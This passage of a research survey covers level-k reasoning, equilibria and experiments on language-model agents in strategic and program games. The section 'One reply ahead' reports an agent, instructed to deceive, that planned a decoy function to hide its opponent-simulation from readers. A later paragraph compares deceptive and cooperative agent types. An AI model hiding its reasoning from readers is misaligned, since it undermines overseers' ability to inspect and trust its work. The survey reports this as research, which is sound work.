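Suppose the supplier in the valve example cancels both orders if both buyers order double. Each buyer then gets 0, and a buyer who orders the usual amount while the other doubles gets 1. The other payoffs stay at 3 each if both order the usual amount and 5 for a buyer who doubles alone. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The best reply to a usual order is to double, and the best reply to a double order is to order the usual amount.

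| Game | Level 0 (default) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess two-thirds | 50 | 33 | 22 | 15 | 10 |
| Guess two-thirds | 100 | 67 | 44 | 30 | 20 |
| Chicken | Usual | Double | Usual | Double | Usual |
| Chicken | Double | Usual | Double | Usual | Double |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Usual | Double | Double | Double | Double |

In chicken, the default affects the order at every depth. If the default is the usual amount, a buyer doubles at every odd depth and orders the usual amount at every even one. The opposite default reverses this pattern. Raising the depth limit from 10 to 11 therefore changes the order, just as changing the default does. A random default has the same effect as the usual amount, because doubling is the better choice whenever the other buyer doubles less than two-thirds of the time. Vidal and Durfee report the same problem in the original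 Recursive Modeling Method, which sometimes gave one answer for an odd number of levels and another for an even number. One remedy was to average the two answers.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the default stops affecting the choice at level 1, because doubling is the best reply to any move. The copying programs in the previous section passed their default up unchanged in the same game, so a default's influence depends on the reasoning rule as well as the payoffs.

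Other games have longer cycles. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) note in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that when players choose from a limited range of whole numbers, the sequence of best replies must end in a fixed point or a cycle. In a game they designed, five players in a ring each pick a number up to 20. Each player earns a large bonus for being exactly 3 below one neighbour and a small one for being exactly 7 above the other. Level-0 players pick the default of 20, players at levels 1 to 9 pick 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, and level-10 players pick 20 again.

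The default level-0 behaviour is also the least settled part of the theory. An earlier study of hide-and-seek games explained people's choices by assuming that level-0 players are drawn to the most salient label. Wolff (2017) measured salience in four experiments, and the model failed to explain behaviour with any of the measurements. A modified version fitted the hide-and-seek data but not the data from a game in which players try to avoid matching each other. In chicken, a wrong assumption about level 0 would reverse the predictions for all higher levels.

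### When both agents stop at the same depth

A level-k player assumes that the other player stops one level earlier, so two players at the same level are both wrong about each other. Suppose both valve buyers reason at level 1 from a default of ordering the usual amount. Each expects the other to order the usual amount, so both double their orders and the supplier cancels both. At level 2, each expects the other to double, so both order the usual amount and get 3 each, although each expected only 1.

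Zhang and Sarkar describe a negotiation in which two agents each claim part of a pool of items, and both get nothing if their claims exceed the pool. Suppose the pool is three books and two hats, and the default is to claim two books. A level-1 agent claims the remaining book and both hats, and a level-2 agent claims two books again. Two agents at the same level, whatever that level is, make identical claims and get nothing, while agents one level apart claim the whole pool without overlap. If two companies use the same model, harness and depth limit, their agents could fail to reach a deal however capable the model is.

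If A stops exactly one level deeper than B, A predicts B correctly but may still earn less than B. For example, when B is at level 1 and A is at level 2, B doubles its order and A orders the usual amount, so B gets 5 and A gets 1. A's order is still the best reply, since doubling would have earned 0. B benefits from reasoning less deeply than A, provided A knows that B does so.

If A misjudges B's depth by one level in either direction, A doubles too and both get 0. A mistake of two levels doesn't affect the payoffs, because B acts the same way at levels 1 and 3. For the same reason, A can't work out B's depth from B's past orders. That is harmless in this game, but A may carry the wrong estimate into a game where B would act differently at levels 1 and 3.

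A company can't escape the problem by choosing its agent's depth strategically. If the default is the usual amount, the agent doubles it if its depth is odd but not if it is even. The companies then play a game of chicken with their depth limits, and each has to predict the other's limit.

Guessing games show more directly why deeper reasoning isn't always better. In the first round of Nagel's experiments with a multiplier of two-thirds, the average guess was 36.7, so the target was 24.5. A level-2 guess of 22 would have been close, a level-4 guess of 10 well off, and the equilibrium guess of 0 even further off. Only 6% to 10% of participants guessed at level 3 or deeper. When the others all reason at a single known level, the best depth is one level above theirs, and going deeper makes the guess worse.

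An agent also can't guard against every opponent by adding levels. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain that an agent that models others to a finite depth may fail to predict a more sophisticated one. To be optimal against everyone, it would have to model the other agent's model of itself, which leads to an impossibility result similar to the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem).

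In a cognitive hierarchy, each player assumes the others are a mix of lower-step players, which hedges against misjudging their depth. Camerer and colleagues find that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games. Suppose the steps follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, with that average. In the chicken version of the valve game, step-1 players double against the random step-0 players. Step-2 players think 40% of the others are at step 0 and 60% at step 1, so they expect doubling 80% of the time and order the usual amount. The alternation stops at step 3. Everyone from that step upwards doubles, because doubling is never common enough among the players below them to deter it.

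The same change keeps the default's influence from fading in the guessing game, because each player allows for some people who never reason at all. From a default of 50, players at steps 1, 2 and 3 guess 33, 27 and 24, and guesses at higher steps level off at about 22. If the default were 100, every guess would be twice as high.

Overestimating an opponent can do more harm than underestimating one. Cutler and Staelin, in *When it Pays to Think about the Competition, and When it Doesn't*, simulated games in which two players take turns and differ in how many moves ahead they can see, a simpler kind of depth than nested beliefs. If making a decision takes any effort, habitually overestimating the opponent's skill is never worthwhile, while habitually underestimating it can be worthwhile in many settings. This is partly because a player's own foresight limits how it can use its beliefs. A player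 who sees four moves ahead makes the same choice whether it thinks the opponent sees three moves ahead or ten.

### Stopping when more thought isn't worth its cost

Extra depth helps more when agents are trying to coordinate. In *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality*, Vidal and Durfee (1995) simulated four predators trying to surround a randomly moving prey on a grid. Predators that reasoned to only one level couldn't predict one another and never caught the prey.

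| Method | Payoff tables built | Turns to trap the prey |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 1 | Never |
| Two levels | 4 | 23.4 |
| Three levels | 13 | 22.4 |
| Four levels | 40 | 17.3 |
| Stop when the gain is too small | 4.2 | 18.5 |
| Move closer, ignoring the others | None | 42.0 |

Each predator models three partners, so each added level roughly triples the number of tables, each with 2,500 entries. The third level took more than three times the work of the second and saved one turn, while the fourth saved five. A designer who tested only two and three levels might have concluded that adding more levels was useless.

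The fifth method in the table replaces the depth limit with a test of whether more reasoning is worth the time. Before building another payoff table, the predator estimates whether the result would change its move, and how much better the new move would be. It subtracts a penalty for the time needed and builds the table only if the result is positive. The penalty can rise steeply as a deadline approaches, which makes the rule a kind of soft timeout. Deeper reasoning that would only confirm the current move has no value under this rule, even if it would make the prediction more accurate.

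This method performed nearly as well as four levels did, with about a tenth of the tables. However, that count excludes the work of building the store of earlier results from which the predators drew their estimates. Vidal and Durfee built it by running the full method to three or four levels on random positions. An agent facing an unfamiliar opponent would have no such store and would have to guess whether further thought was worthwhile.

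### Equilibrium instead of a cut-off

Equilibrium reasoning removes the depth limit. The agent works out an equilibrium of the game and plays its own part in it. Camerer and colleagues describe players in equilibrium as rational and accurate in predicting one another's strategies. Accurate prediction is a demanding condition, because even common knowledge of rationality (everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) doesn't guarantee it. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* notes that in many games this common knowledge doesn't restrict behaviour at all. In Chicken, for example, a rational buyer could double if it believes the other won't, or hold back if it believes the other will.

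An infinite hierarchy gives a usable answer if the best replies approach the same point from any plausible default. In the guessing game, each level multiplies the guess by two-thirds, so every default leads to 0. Nagel also ran sessions with a multiplier of 4/3, where everyone guessing 0 and everyone guessing 100 are both equilibria. In that version, a default of 50 climbs to 67, then 89, then 100, and only a default of exactly 0 stays at 0. Near an equilibrium, a small difference in the starting belief shrinks from one level to the next if the slope of the best reply is between −1 and 1, and grows if the slope is steeper in either direction.

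Chicken fails this test. It has two equilibria in which one buyer doubles and the other doesn't, but the payoffs give no reason to prefer either one. Identical agents with identical information can't settle on one unless something distinguishes the agents, such as a rule that the older customer has priority. In the third equilibrium, each buyer independently doubles with probability two-thirds, so the supplier cancels both orders in 44% of games, and each buyer averages 1.67. Level-k reasoning doesn't lead to this equilibrium either, because a buyer will always double if it expects the other to double even slightly less than two-thirds of the time, and never double if it expects slightly more. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes equilibrium as the limit of infinitely deep reasoning, which is true of the guessing game but not of chicken.

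In 1994, Vidal and Durfee analysed an attempt to make recursive modelling reach this kind of equilibrium. Agents near the bottom of the chain only leaned towards the better action, and agents at each higher level favoured it more strongly. In one example, the equilibrium was to choose the first option a third of the time. The chain's answer moved towards this at first, but the balance point stopped attracting it at about 42%, and the answer then swung to always or never. Making the preference strengthen more gradually didn't fix this. In another game, the method targeted an equilibrium worth 7/3 to each player when a different one was worth 5.

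When there is one equilibrium and best replies lead to it, equilibrium reasoning gives an answer that doesn't depend on a default or on whether a depth limit is odd or even, and it may take much less computation. Vidal and Durfee suggest that an agent may sometimes do better to assume common knowledge and act quickly, even though the assumption is arguably never true.

Repetition can also bring shallow reasoners close to an equilibrium. Nagel's groups played four rounds, seeing the results after each. With multipliers below 1, the guesses fell towards 0, even though the most common depth stayed at two steps from the previous round's average. If everyone applied two steps to the last average, an opening average of 36.7 would fall to 16, then 7, then 3. Nagel thinks people used a simpler rule, adjusting in whichever direction would have helped them in the previous round.

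The case for a finite depth is strongest when agents meet for the first time. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that an equilibrium doesn't specify what an agent should do if it expects the other to depart from it, and that a game with several equilibria may offer no way to choose between them. With a truncated model, the agent can choose an action in both situations, and the designer can cap the computation in advance. The agent can also use specific information about the other side, such as robot 1's knowledge of the trees.

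## Experiments: how many steps ahead language models reason about others

In the theory, the designer sets an agent's depth as a number, but a language model has no such setting. The designer can ask it to reason three levels deep, or build a harness that makes it do so, but must then judge from its moves whether it did.

### Prompting for depth

*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first method for making a model reason to a chosen depth. A harness handles the nesting by calling the model separately for each player's decision. To choose a move at K = 3, the harness first prompts the model to predict what each opponent would do at K = 2. Each prediction requires further calls to predict what every other player would do at K = 1, where players choose without predicting anyone else's move. (K = 1 corresponds to level 0 in the previous section, and K = 3 to level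 2.) With five players, one move takes 5 calls at K = 2, 21 at K = 3 and 85 at K = 4. Storing and reusing repeated answers would cut the 21 calls to 10.

The main test was a version of the guessing game in which five players try to hit 80% of the average. If 50 counts as level 0, GPT-4's average first guess corresponded to a depth of 0.25 with an ordinary prompt, 1.18 with K = 2 and 1.89 with K = 3. The method therefore worked roughly as intended. At K = 2, GPT-4 won an average of 65% of rounds against seven kinds of opponent, compared with 41% using the next best prompt. The method also helped in an auction for scarce water and in a negotiation game, but it didn't significantly help GPT-4o in a set of realistic social scenarios.

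Raising K from 2 to 3 increased the win rate against K = 2 opponents from 52% to 60%, but lowered it from 82% to 77% against opponents with the ordinary prompt. The changes fit the theory, in which the best depth is one level above the opponent's. But each figure comes from about a hundred rounds, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Later work undermined some of this evidence. Zhang and Sarkar point out that the negotiation game can't show how many steps ahead a model reasons, and that guessing games are so well known that a model may remember how people play them.

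### Games in which every depth looks different

An observer can infer an agent's depth from its move only if each depth leads to a different move. In the negotiation game, level-0 and level-2 agents make the same claim, so an observer can't distinguish an agent that has thought two steps ahead from one that hasn't thought ahead at all. Different depths can also lead to the same move in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma.

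In Zhang and Sarkar's ring game, described in the previous section, each level from 0 to 9 chooses a different number. The first four choices are 20, 17, 14 and 11, but the next is 18, which breaks the pattern of subtracting 3. When both neighbours choose 11, choosing 18 earns 21 points with the small bonus, choosing 20 earns 20 with no bonus, and choosing 8 earns 18 even with the large bonus. An answer of 8 therefore shows that a model is merely continuing the pattern.

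The other three games are altered versions of familiar ones:

- In the request game, each of two players asks for 50 to 70 points and receives that amount. A player gets 24 extra for asking for exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 extra for exactly 1 less. The choices run 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.
- In the all-pay auction, two players bid 0 to 10 for a prize worth 12, and both pay their bids. Each level bids 1 more than the last.
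- In the Nash demand game, two players claim shares of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the lower claimant gets 80% of their claim and the other gets nothing. The claims run from 20 down to 11, and then 9.

A model can get almost all of these right by repeating one subtraction or addition, so only the ring game tests whether it works through the levels.

The experiment covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct depth ran from 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasons. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, and nothing in the prompt mentioned levels. Each combination ran 20 times, for about 3,200 trials per model. (A trial with no submitted move counted as wrong, a scoring default of the kind that all such test code needs.)

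### One step short

When the prompt described the opponent, Qwen and DeepSeek chose the correct move in 83% to 93% of trials in every game. Gemma was correct in about 88% of trials in the three two-player games and 71% in the ring. Sonnet was correct in 41% to 54% of trials, or 91% to 100% if answers one level off count as correct.

The models' written reasoning explains most of this. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted each chain of predicted moves from it without seeing the correct answer. Nearly every step in Sonnet's chains was a best reply to the step before, but the chains were too short.

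Sonnet began to fall short just above level 4, where the prompts also changed. The prompts described the opponent's thinking in words for opponents up to level 3, but gave a number for higher levels, such as "Your opponent is Level 5". The correct reply to that prompt was a level-6 move, but Sonnet may have played at the level stated in the prompt. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of wording and depth.

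An agent that misses by one level can lose many points. In the request game, a level-5 opponent asks for 60. The correct reply is 58, which earns 82 points with the bonus. An agent one step short also asks for 60 and earns 60, when it could have earned 70 by ignoring the opponent and asking for the maximum. The harness in *K-Level Reasoning* avoids this kind of error by using code to count the levels reliably.

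### Inferring depth from past moves

Accuracy changed a great deal when the models had to work out the opponent's level themselves. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models on the least noisy histories. The last column shows how often a perfect player would have given the answer counted as correct, calculated from the formula that generated the opponents' past moves.

| Game | Opponent described | 30 past moves | Perfect reply to the noisy opponent |
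|---|---|---|---|
| Request game | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% | 80% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% | 44% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% | 10% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0% |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that having to infer depth from behaviour sharply reduces accuracy in some games. Their figure of under 3% in Nash demand may overstate the failure, because they count only one answer as correct, the best reply to an opponent who never strays from its level. The opponents in the histories often strayed. A level-3 opponent in Nash demand should claim 17, but it does so only 44% of the time and usually claims a little less otherwise. Against that opponent, the claim scored as correct, 16, earns 5.7 points on average, while a claim of 13 earns about 9.4.

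The auction results suggest the same. Against opponents at levels 1 to 8, the most profitable bid is one higher than the bid that counted as correct, because it also beats an opponent who bids slightly too much. The models' accuracy rises from 10–18% to 78–90% when answers one level off also count as correct. So the low scores may largely reflect sensible replies to unpredictable opponents. The ring game results fit this explanation less well, since the models gave the expected answer more often than a perfect player would have. Scoring each answer by the points it earned would help test it.

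The same doubt applies to the study's most striking failure. At the deepest level of the request game, the models correctly expected the opponent to ask for 52, so the answer scored as correct was 50. In 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70, the level-0 choice. They may have given up and used this default, but it was also the better choice. The opponent asks for 52 only 76% of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 68 points on average, while asking for 70 always earns 70. One level earlier, where the answer scored as correct is still slightly better than asking for 70, the models generally gave it. An owner who saw only the final move couldn't tell whether the agent had fallen back on its default or calculated that the default was best.

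With noisier histories, accuracy fell and the models' stated beliefs no longer matched their moves. The models did better in trials where they wrote that the opponent was reasoning about them. DeepSeek, for example, was right in 21% of those trials and 10% of the others. This is only a correlation, and the histories in those trials may have been easier to read.

Past moves can also improve an agent's predictions without any reasoning about beliefs. In *K-Level Reasoning*, GPT-4's predictions became more accurate over ten rounds, and Zhang and colleagues credit this to a growing understanding of higher-order beliefs. But the average guess in a guessing game tends to fall steadily, so following the trend would also improve predictions.

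*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two explanations. Fifty copies of GPT-5 each decided whether to pay a posted price to join a project whose value rose as more of the others joined. The equilibrium depends only on the current price, so the order of earlier prices shouldn't matter to an agent that finds the equilibrium by reasoning. When prices rose steadily, seeing three past rounds cut the typical gap between actual and equilibrium participation from 6.2 agents to 0.8. When prices jumped up and down, it cut the gap from 15.9 to 7.3. When the project's value depended more strongly on how many others joined, the gap under jumping prices was 14.2 even when agents saw past rounds.

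Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly extrapolate trends, but some of their data don't fit this conclusion well. In another irregular sequence, history cut the gap from 17.2 to 3.3. Without history, the gap ranged from 6.2 to 17.2 depending on the order of prices, even though an agent that sees only the current price can't know that order. Some of the apparent effect of trends may therefore be variation between runs.

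### Depth without instructions

Teo studied how deeply models reason when nobody tells them to. The study tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and also varied sampling temperature, numerical precision, instruction tuning and prompt framing, for 360 combinations in total. The models played the two-thirds guessing game once and a public goods game for ten rounds. In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each player. Each player therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

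Of these settings, only model size clearly affected reasoning depth. Larger models generally made lower guesses, with exceptions at 3 and 32 billion parameters. In the public goods game, larger models also responded more to what others gave. When told that the others' average contribution had risen by one token, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more, and the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more. People usually give 0.5 to 0.7 more.

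The other settings mostly affected something other than reasoning depth. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had the largest effect on opening contributions, which it increased. Teo interprets this as a higher opening level, but larger contributions are further from the equilibrium of contributing nothing, so it seems more natural to call the tuned models more cooperative. A higher temperature made choices more varied but didn't produce the mix of depths found among people. Framing the game as cooperative or competitive made no overall difference, although larger models gave less under competitive framing and smaller ones gave more.

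Numerical precision made no difference on average either, but it did for the 3-billion-parameter model. In its most compressed form, that model guessed about 0.9, which looks like very deep reasoning, while at higher precision it guessed 44.5 or 39.2. A company that compresses a model to save money could unintentionally change how deeply it appears to reason.

The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. How many steps of reasoning that represents depends on the model's default guess. If the default is 50, as is usually assumed, 44.44 is less than a third of a level, which would make the largest model one of the shallowest reasoners. But 44.44 is also two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so it would be the level-2 guess if the default were 100. Teo's data don't show which default the model used.

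Teo calls the models static because they kept the same level as the game went on. People reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as theory suggests. But at all but one temperature, it kept contributing even when the prompt identified the final round, although nobody could punish it afterwards. Teo notes that stronger models in another benchmark do defect in the last round, so this failure probably reflects the size or age of the models.

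### Pairing agents of equal and unequal depth

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the previous section's prediction that two agents at the same depth would often get in each other's way. (Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others think.) The experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, in a harness that fixed each agent at depth 0, 1 or 2 by having it first predict what its partner would do at one depth lower. The agents couldn't communicate and always shared a goal.

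In the simplest task, each agent picks A or B, and both earn 5 points if their choices differ. Every game starts with the agents on the same letter. A depth-0 agent responds to its partner's last choice by switching. A depth-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays. A depth-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two agents at the same depth make the same move, as do agents at depths 0 and 2, so their letters still match. Agents one level apart choose different letters from the first round.

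The results followed this logic closely. The table also includes a grid where two agents must pass each other in a narrow space and a kitchen where they make soup together. Those columns show the number of steps taken, with failures counted as the maximum of 30 or 100 steps.

| Depths | A or B (75 points possible) | Narrow grid | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 30 | 84–100 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 95–99 |
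| One level apart | 75 | 7–8 | 44–51 |

(Mu and colleagues call agents one level apart "aligned", so in their terms two agents of equal depth are misaligned.)

Adding levels to both agents doesn't fix this, so Mu and colleagues built an agent that adapts its depth. It predicts its partner's next move at all three depths, tracks which depth has been most accurate, and responds to that depth's prediction. It scored 70 to 75 points with partners of any fixed depth. But two adaptive agents scored 0 together, presumably because they kept revising their estimates in the same way at the same time. A version that chose among the depths at random, favouring those with better records, scored 68 with a copy of itself.

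Randomness also helped in a variant with three letters and a higher temperature. Pairs of equal depth scored 41 to 59 points when they could see only the last move, while agents one level apart scored 47 to 74. A little randomness could be useful when two companies run the same purchasing agent and the agents would otherwise keep making the same choice.

These agents had the same goal. In competitive games, a one-level gap may benefit only one side, as when K = 3 beat K = 2 in the guessing game.

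### Replying to the average

Both *K-Level Reasoning* and the adaptive agent still build one prediction inside another. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, avoid nesting because of its cost. If party i considers bᵢ options at each step and the reasoning goes d levels deep, the number of branches is

(b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ)^d.

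For two buyers who each consider three order sizes, that is 9 branches at one level and 6,561 at four. Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s for finding equilibria, replaces the levels with rounds. In each round, every player makes the best reply to the average of what the others have done so far. Shen and colleagues apply it to strategies written in ordinary language:

1. For each party, the model writes an initial strategy.
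2. It summarises all the strategies written so far for each party, as a stand-in for the average.
3. For each party, it writes a best reply to the other parties' summaries and adds it to that party's history.
4. After a fixed number of rounds of steps 2 and 3, it summarises each party's history into a final strategy.

With two parties and four rounds, this takes 20 model calls. The number of rounds is still a limit and the initial strategy is still a default, but the default becomes one entry in a growing history.

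In the chicken version of the valve game, exact fictitious play would remove the difference between odd and even depths. Each buyer doubles its order whenever the other has doubled less than two-thirds of the time, so the share of double orders settles near two-thirds, as in the equilibrium where both buyers choose at random. But the method doesn't determine which buyer should give way, so if each buyer then doubled independently at that rate, the supplier would still often cancel both orders.

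Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) had already tried a similar approach with Llama-2-70B in *Game of Thoughts*. One version responded only to the previous level, another to a random mixture of all earlier levels, and a third to an equilibrium among the strategies found so far. The resulting strategies were stronger and harder to exploit than those from ordinary or step-by-step prompts.

Shen and colleagues tested their method with Qwen3.5-35B on 13 games and negotiations. They measured its average payoff against eight rival methods and its robustness, which is the lowest payoff after an attacker has spent up to ten rounds adapting to the strategy.

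| Method | Average payoff | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Debate between agents | 0.496 | 0.363 |
| Prompt to reason about others' thinking | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| Fictitious play, latest strategy only | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| Fictitious play, all past strategies | 0.533 | 0.421 |

Fictitious play barely improves average payoff over the theory-of-mind prompt. It improves robustness more, but most of that gain disappears if each agent replies only to the latest strategy, so the benefit seems to come from having to do reasonably well against a range of opponents. The benefit was clearest in games with chance or hidden information, such as simplified poker. Simpler methods often did better in noughts and crosses and other games where a player can work backwards from the end. The theory-of-mind prompt had a slightly higher average payoff across the four bargaining scenarios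 (0.521 against 0.508), so the results are weak evidence that fictitious play would get a buyer better deals.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the version that used only the latest strategy scored 0.899, against 0.500 for the full method, because it quickly settled on always defecting. A high score against these rivals therefore doesn't show that a method achieves cooperation.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) explains why one-step replies can get stuck in this way. An agent that predicts only the next move and replies to it can, under certain assumptions about how it learns, approach an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Sustained cooperation depends on what happens in later rounds, so the agent has to compare plans for the rest of the game. Tests with Qwen 3.5-27B in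 five repeated games supported this distinction. A purchasing agent that deals with the same supplier every month would need to compare plans over future months, no matter how many one-step replies it can compute.

### How much applies to stronger models

Teo's results are the least likely to carry over to the best models of late 2026, because they come from one older family of fairly small models. Zhang and Sarkar used more capable models, but a stronger model may well make fewer counting errors than Sonnet 4.6, and a clearer prompt alone might prevent them. It is also unclear whether a stronger model would gain as much from fictitious play as Qwen3.5-35B did.

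The problem with equal depths should last longer, because it follows from the structure of the game. Mu and colleagues found that it was worse when the agents' choices were less random, so a stronger model that follows a fixed depth exactly could fail more consistently. A stronger model without a fixed depth might find another way to break the tie, such as letting the agent with the earlier order number go first, but these experiments didn't test that.

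The newest models in this research still have trouble keeping track of nested beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are recent but not their makers' strongest models. The questions ask, for example, where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched together as the cake was moved, a single fact is enough to answer the question. In Hi-ToM, an older benchmark, only 3 of 120 questions at this depth required a separate event for each layer of belief. High scores on such tests therefore overstated how deeply models reason.

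When You and colleagues wrote questions that did need a separate event for each layer, the accuracy of GPT-6 Sol's direct answers fell from 92% with one layer to 32.5% with four, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 69.5% to 16%. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-6 Sol got 42% of the four-layer questions right in the written stories. People who couldn't reread the stories got about 7%.

This is consistent with the high scores at depth 10 in Zhang and Sarkar's games, where the prompt supplied the payoffs and a starting point, and each level repeated the same kind of calculation. In the stories, the model has to remember who saw what, and who knew that they saw it. A purchasing agent with a clear table of payoffs faces a problem like the games. If it has to work out which of a supplier's staff have read which emails, the problem is like the stories, and the agent may lose track after two or three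 layers.

Part of the remedy is again to move the nested reasoning out of the model. You et al. had the model go through each story once and record who witnessed each event and who knew about it. An ordinary program then looked up the answers. With this method, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy on the four-layer story questions rose to 76%.

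## Experiments: agents that read each other's code, and agents that must guess

The models in the previous section knew the other player only from a description or a record of its moves. In a program game, they can read its code. At the other extreme, Anthropic had agents work on a shared system without telling them that anyone else was using it.

### Predicting what a program will do

Reading another agent's code helps only if the reader can work out how that agent will behave. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The programs analysed the code so badly that the top three finishers were ones that ignored it and played at random.

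Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner checked the answers by running the code. They removed the comments and disguised the class names so that models wouldn't recognise famous strategies, and in a harder version they scrambled every name in the code. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with disguised class names and 84% with everything scrambled. Some models did well only when the prompt asked them to reason first. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40%, worse than a coin toss, to 80%. Strategies that use random numbers were harder to predict.

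At 88% accuracy, the best model misread about 29 of the 239 programs. The test is also easier than a real program game. A player who always cooperates isn't predicting anything, so the model can trace one program to its end without meeting a regress. A correct answer also doesn't show whether a player can safely defect, because tit for tat and unconditional cooperation both count as a "yes", but only tit for tat retaliates.

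### Replying to last round's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all running the model Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten rounds. In every round, each agent described a strategy in words and turned it into a program, and the two programs played ten moves of a game. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players therefore cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

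An agent writing its program for round 6 could see the opponent's program from round 5, but not the one the opponent was writing at the same time. This rule prevents an infinite regress, because last round's program is finished and an agent can study it, write a reply and stop. If each agent had to read the other's current program before writing its own, neither could start. In level-k terms, the opponent's previous program is the level-0 default, and the harness allows one best reply to it per round.

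The drawback is that the reply may be out of date. Suppose the valve buyers are playing chicken, and each submits a program that places the best order against the other's last program. If both ordered the usual amount last month, both will double their orders this month, and the supplier will cancel both. Next month both will order the usual amount, and the month after that both will double again, because each program is the best reply to one that the other buyer has just replaced.

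The harness also gave each program the other's current code once both were final, and each could inspect that code during play. The prompt suggested parsing the code, which always finishes. A program that ran its opponent's code instead could have started a chain of nested simulations.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how each program used its opponent's text, and found that this use was highest in the first round and then fell sharply in both games. This is probably because the agents had no earlier program to study in the first round, so any analysis had to happen inside the program itself. From the second round on, an agent could read its opponent's previous code before writing its own program, and let that program respond to the opponent's moves. The agents still reacted to each other, and a judge model, GPT-4o, classed only 9.9% of the later strategies as independent of the opponent's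 previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat.

This weakens the link to program equilibrium, because a program that ignores its opponent's code can retaliate only after it sees a defection or its agent rewrites it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the outcomes approximate program equilibria, but after the first round the play was closer to an ordinary repeated game.

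### One reply ahead

One program did simulate its opponent. The agent that wrote it had instructions to deceive where useful and was playing the ninth round of a Coin Game match. It had read the opponent's last program and concluded that the opponent chose coins by a fixed rule, without using randomness or reading anyone else's code. The new program listed its own possible moves, simulated the opponent's reply to each, and picked the move with the best resulting score. The chain of simulations ends there because the simulated opponent doesn't predict anything.

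A cut-off like this is only as good as the model at the bottom. The program used a copy of the opponent's old rule and never looked at its current code, so any rewrite could have made the prediction wrong. The published program also appears to contain a mistake. It passes the two coins to the simulated opponent in the wrong order, so the simulation heads for the blue coin when the real opponent would usually go for the red one. (The agent's written plan called for a decoy function to hide the simulation from readers, but the final program has no decoy.)

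Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner compared agents told to maximise their score, to do so cooperatively, or to deceive where useful. Deception brought little advantage overall. All three types scored best against the cooperative type but exploited it only moderately.

To see which type would spread, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner fed the average scores into replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which a type becomes more common when it earns more than the population average. In the Coin Game, the plain score maximisers took over from any starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mixture. The three types were the same model with different instructions, so this is weak evidence about competition between different companies' agents.

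A further experiment revisited the programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents that could not coordinate each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar as well as identical code. Over ten matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and when both had just cooperated, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases. However, the prompt included advice to fall back on something like tit for tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Tit for tat also keeps cooperating once both sides have done so, so the fallback may explain much of the cooperation.

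### Taking turns to rewrite

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, stop the regress by letting only one agent change its program at a time:

1. Agent B's program stays fixed while a language model, o4-mini, writes a reply for agent A.
2. The harness runs A's program against B's, and the model revises it in response to errors and scores.
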